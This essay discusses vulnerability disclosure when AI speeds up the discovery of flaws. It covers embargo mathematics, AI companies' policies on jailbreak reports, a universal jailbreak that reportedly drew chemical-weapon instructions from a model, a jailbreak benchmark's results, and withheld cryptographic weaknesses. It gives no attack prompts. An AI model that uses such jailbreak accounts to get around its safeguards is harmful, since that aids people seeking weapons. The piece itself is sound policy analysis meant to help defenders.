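Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until somebody else finds it. If others find it at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the probability that the secret lasts *t* years is

*e*^(−*λt*).

If secrets get out at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that a flaw stays secret is 88% for a 90-day embargo, about 37% for two years, and less than 1% for ten years. A flaw that is fairly safe under an ordinary embargo can therefore be almost certain to get out if the plan is never to disclose it. The original finder may not know that it has got out, because an attacker who finds the flaw has every reason to keep quiet.

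AI probably raises the rate. If the rate doubles to 1 a year, the chance of lasting two years falls to 14%. In April 2026 this possibility started a debate among open-source maintainers. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, opened it by writing that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with AI, and that embargoes on such flaws were therefore pointless (quoted in Walton 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

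In a later message in the same discussion, Stanley (2026) added practical reasons for publishing reports at once. So many reports were arriving that volunteers sometimes broke embargoes by accident. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with repairs, and the companies running those services might train new models on them. If the reports were public, many more people could help.

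Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from customers' prompts. New data also took about six months to reach a public model, twice as long as Stanley's longest embargo. They argued that because AI services are slow and expensive, saying someone else could use one to find the same flaw amounts to saying that any flaw can be found with enough time and money.

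That last argument shows only that rediscovery takes some time, which could still be short. The work of searching for a flaw is less of an obstacle to a spy agency than to a volunteer, and it shrinks as models improve. Stanley settled on using embargoes only when necessary, which seems sensible for flaws that people can repair quickly. The debate is more worrying for flaws that nobody can repair, because if volunteers struggle to keep secrets for 90 days, they can hardly plan on keeping them for ten years.

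### What can defenders do with the news?

A finder deciding whether to publish has to consider the chance that others will find the same weakness, whether defenders can act on the news, how much detail they need, how many systems are exposed, and how much work publication would save an attacker.

Even when a flaw cannot be fixed, defenders can often replace the faulty product, disconnect it or watch it more closely. For example, someone with secrets to protect could replace an old iPhone that had the checkm8 flaw. If defenders can do nothing, publishing the flaw mainly informs attackers.

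Defenders and attackers don't always need the same details. The owner of a bank's computers needs to know which encryption method is weak and what to use instead, but not how to break it, as an attacker would. With software bugs, the two kinds of detail are harder to separate. Heldt and colleagues gave three AI systems crash reports for 209 known flaws. The systems reproduced the attack in 77% to 96% of cases and produced a working repair in 57% to 85%. The flaws were already public, so the systems may have learned about some of them in training. Even so, a crash report that a maintainer needs may now contain most of what an attacker needs.

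The number of exposed systems affects the decision in two ways. A flaw in a billion devices can do more harm than a flaw in a hundred, so there is more reason to be careful about disclosing it. But the finder also cannot warn a billion owners privately, as they could a hundred.

Publishing a weakness does the most harm when it saves attackers difficult work. If experts spend a year finding an attack and then publish the program that carries it out, a criminal may be able to run it in an afternoon. But a new jailbreak for an open-weight model saves little work for attackers who can already fine-tune away the model's refusals.

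### How AI companies handle reports

AI companies often reject reports of the flaws they find hardest to repair. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make their own models, only 8% lacked a reporting channel.

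Eight of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, some because jailbreaks may not be fixable. Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI excluded problems that "cannot be fixed directly". By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mentioned *model extraction*, in which an outsider copies a model through its answers, accepted reports of it. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies take model extraction seriously because it threatens their own intellectual property.

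The companies' reasoning makes sense for a bounty programme, which pays for flaws that engineers can remove, but it is a poor reason to have no reporting channel at all. If a company can't remove a weakness, other people may have to protect themselves from it, and they can't do that if the company never accepts the report.

Channels for reporting jailbreaks often come with a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without permission. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

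A criminal could use a published jailbreak before companies block it. That risk justifies keeping the prompt secret while the company works on a defence, but not permanent silence about whether the weakness existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies at once. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Anthropic adopted similar terms for computer security jailbreaks after the government's order against Fable 5. Anyone can report such a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

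Some reports get no useful answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a company that acknowledges a report can't later claim it didn't know. This is plausible, although a badly run mailbox would also explain the lack of a human reply.

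In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. It gives researchers a reporting route that no AI company controls, but it still depends on the companies' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report and warn every affected company at the same time.

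### How much of a test to publish

People who test AI models have to decide how much to publish even when they have not discovered anything new. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, faced this decision when it tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that unsafe answers rose from 11% without jailbreaks to 19% with them. They advise evaluators to weigh four properties of a weakness before publishing, along with its possible consequences:

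| Property | What to ask | Reason for more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the worst realistic harm? | It could help someone build a weapon |
| Transferability | Does the attack work on other models? | One publication exposes many companies |
| Scalability | Can attackers repeat it cheaply? | A program can run it thousands of times |
| Patchability | Can anyone repair it for all users? | People have already downloaded the model |

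MLCommons published each model's overall grade but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. It keeps the full evidence for approved auditors. Because nobody can take back published results, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

That rule alone would favour withholding almost everything, but the team also asked who could use the results. Experts on child protection advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish them. It has not done so because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error, and a wrong result would unfairly blame a company or falsely reassure the public.

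Patchability is harder to apply than the other three properties because a flaw that nobody can patch gives developers reason both to say less and to tell users sooner. Attackers can use the flaw for longer, but users also cannot wait for the developer to protect them. In practice, this often favours publishing what users should do and withholding how to carry out the attack.

### Two attacks that Anthropic published

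In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. A cryptographic flaw may lie in the mathematics, in which case it cannot be repaired and users can only move to a different method.

In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

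The attack on HAWK was an easy case for publication. No working system depended on HAWK, so publication gave attackers no target and the designers could act at once. They withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the claim within hours by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers keys. Had Anthropic kept the attack secret, companies might have built HAWK into products that they could not later change.

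On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on some of the problems that the new post-quantum standards depend on, which involve *lattices*, or regular grids of points. Many systems were exposed in principle, so Anthropic took more care in this case. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it first showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so publication gave criminals nothing they could use. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

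### The findings that two companies kept secret

The third case was much harder because the weak cryptography was used across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But they brought the replacement of their own cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the longer-term danger seriously.

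ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three US agencies that had announced the discoveries on 2 December, did not name the affected methods, but information about which ones were affected began to leak within hours. The NSA's accompanying advice told owners to look for several methods, including most *elliptic curves*, a family of methods that protect websites, messages and cryptocurrencies, but exempted two large curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from this that the popular 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought.

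Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each family, so a method it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance never describes the listed methods as broken. Valsorda may therefore be wrong, but a good guess about where to look is valuable to an attacker even without certainty.

Defenders had to guess too, and some guessed differently. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was also affected, whereas the NSA suggested strong RSA keys as a stopgap. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that Prince later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The disagreement mattered a great deal to owners of systems that cannot yet use the new standards. Strong RSA keys will protect them for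 now if only the smaller curves are weak, but if RSA is weak as well, they may spend months on a useless change.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that such uncertainty will lead to a rushed and expensive replacement that disables important systems. Soghoian also criticises NIST because it seemed to express confidence only about the published lattice research. Two days later, the companies partly filled that gap by confirming that the secret findings do not affect the new standards. This helped people choosing a replacement and gave attackers almost no useful information, so the agencies could probably have said it on the first day.

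### Should companies stop looking?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks research should continue even if it could lead to a discovery too dangerous to publish. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research itself. Cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public. A halt also would not stop adversaries from making a mathematical discovery, since nobody can assume it will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

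The first argument for restraint is that an undisclosed discovery can be stolen. Both companies' security is reportedly too weak to stop a leading spy agency. If only a few unreleased models can find these weaknesses, adversaries may need some time to catch up, and stealing any attack the companies have written down could save them that time. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at findings for the agency. The companies did not mention a halt in their statement the day before.

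The two sides disagree mainly about how soon others would make the same discovery. Suppose replacing a weak method takes four years and is already under way because of quantum computers. If adversaries would find the weakness at a rate of 0.5 a year, they have an 86% chance of finding it before the replacement is finished, and an early warning is very valuable. At 0.05 a year, the chance is only 18%. Searching for the weakness may then do more harm than good, because it creates a dangerous secret about a method that will soon be replaced.

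The evidence from 2026 favours the higher rate. Two years of expert review did not predict how long HAWK would last against AI, and two companies separately found weaknesses in common cryptography within months. They have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, rediscovery is already fast; if not, there may be many more to find. Both possibilities support continuing the research, as Goldwasser argues, and tightening security around it, which her argument allows.

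### Choices between silence and full publication

A small calculation helps to compare the options. Suppose that a weak encryption method will stay in use for ten years unless its owners learn of the weakness. Others find the weakness at a rate of 0.5 a year, which rises to 0.7 if a public warning tells them that there is something to find. If the finder publishes everything, attackers need half a year to build a working attack. When attackers find the weakness at a rate *λ* and the method stays in use for *m* years, the average time for which they can exploit it is

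*m* − (1 − *e*^(−*λm*))/*λ*.

| What the finder does | Years of exposure if owners can replace the method in two years | Years of exposure if they cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tells the owners privately | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Warns the public without details | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Warns now and publishes details in two years | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Publishes everything now | 1.5 | 9.5 |

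If owners can replace the method, silence is far worse than any other choice, including full publication. If they can't, silence and private warnings are the best choices, though they still leave eight years of exposure, which is a poor result.

Telling only the owners looks best in the table because the calculation assumes that nobody leaks the secret. If 50 people know about the flaw and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret for five years is only 8%. Private warnings therefore suit a flaw in a few power stations better than a flaw in every web browser. They also favour large companies, which governments and AI developers know how to reach, over small ones and volunteers.

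A public warning reaches everyone, but it has to be clear. If a vague warning makes the replacement take three years instead of two, average exposure rises from 0.9 years to 1.7, which is worse than publishing everything. A finder can make a warning more convincing without revealing the method, for example by breaking a test key that an independent cryptographer has chosen. This works only if the attack is already practical, and it would also alarm the public.

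Another option is to publish the defence before disclosing the weakness. The December advice came close to this, because the move to post-quantum cryptography protects against both the secret weaknesses and future quantum computers. The agencies could have brought the deadlines forward and mentioned only quantum computers, which would have given attackers no new clue. But owners would have had less reason to hurry, and people might have distrusted later advice once they learned what the agencies had left out. Faster replacement also wouldn't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

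A fixed date for publishing the details gives owners a deadline and lets outside experts eventually check the claim, but it may arrive before the owners have replaced their systems. With an ordinary bug, the finder can accept that risk because late users can still install the repair within minutes, but replacing the cryptography in a power station can take years. The finder could instead tie publication to progress, for instance by waiting until owners have replaced 95% of the exposed systems, with a final date so that slow owners cannot delay it forever. If attackers start using the weakness earlier, secrecy no longer protects anyone from them, and the finder should publish whatever helps the remaining owners defend themselves.
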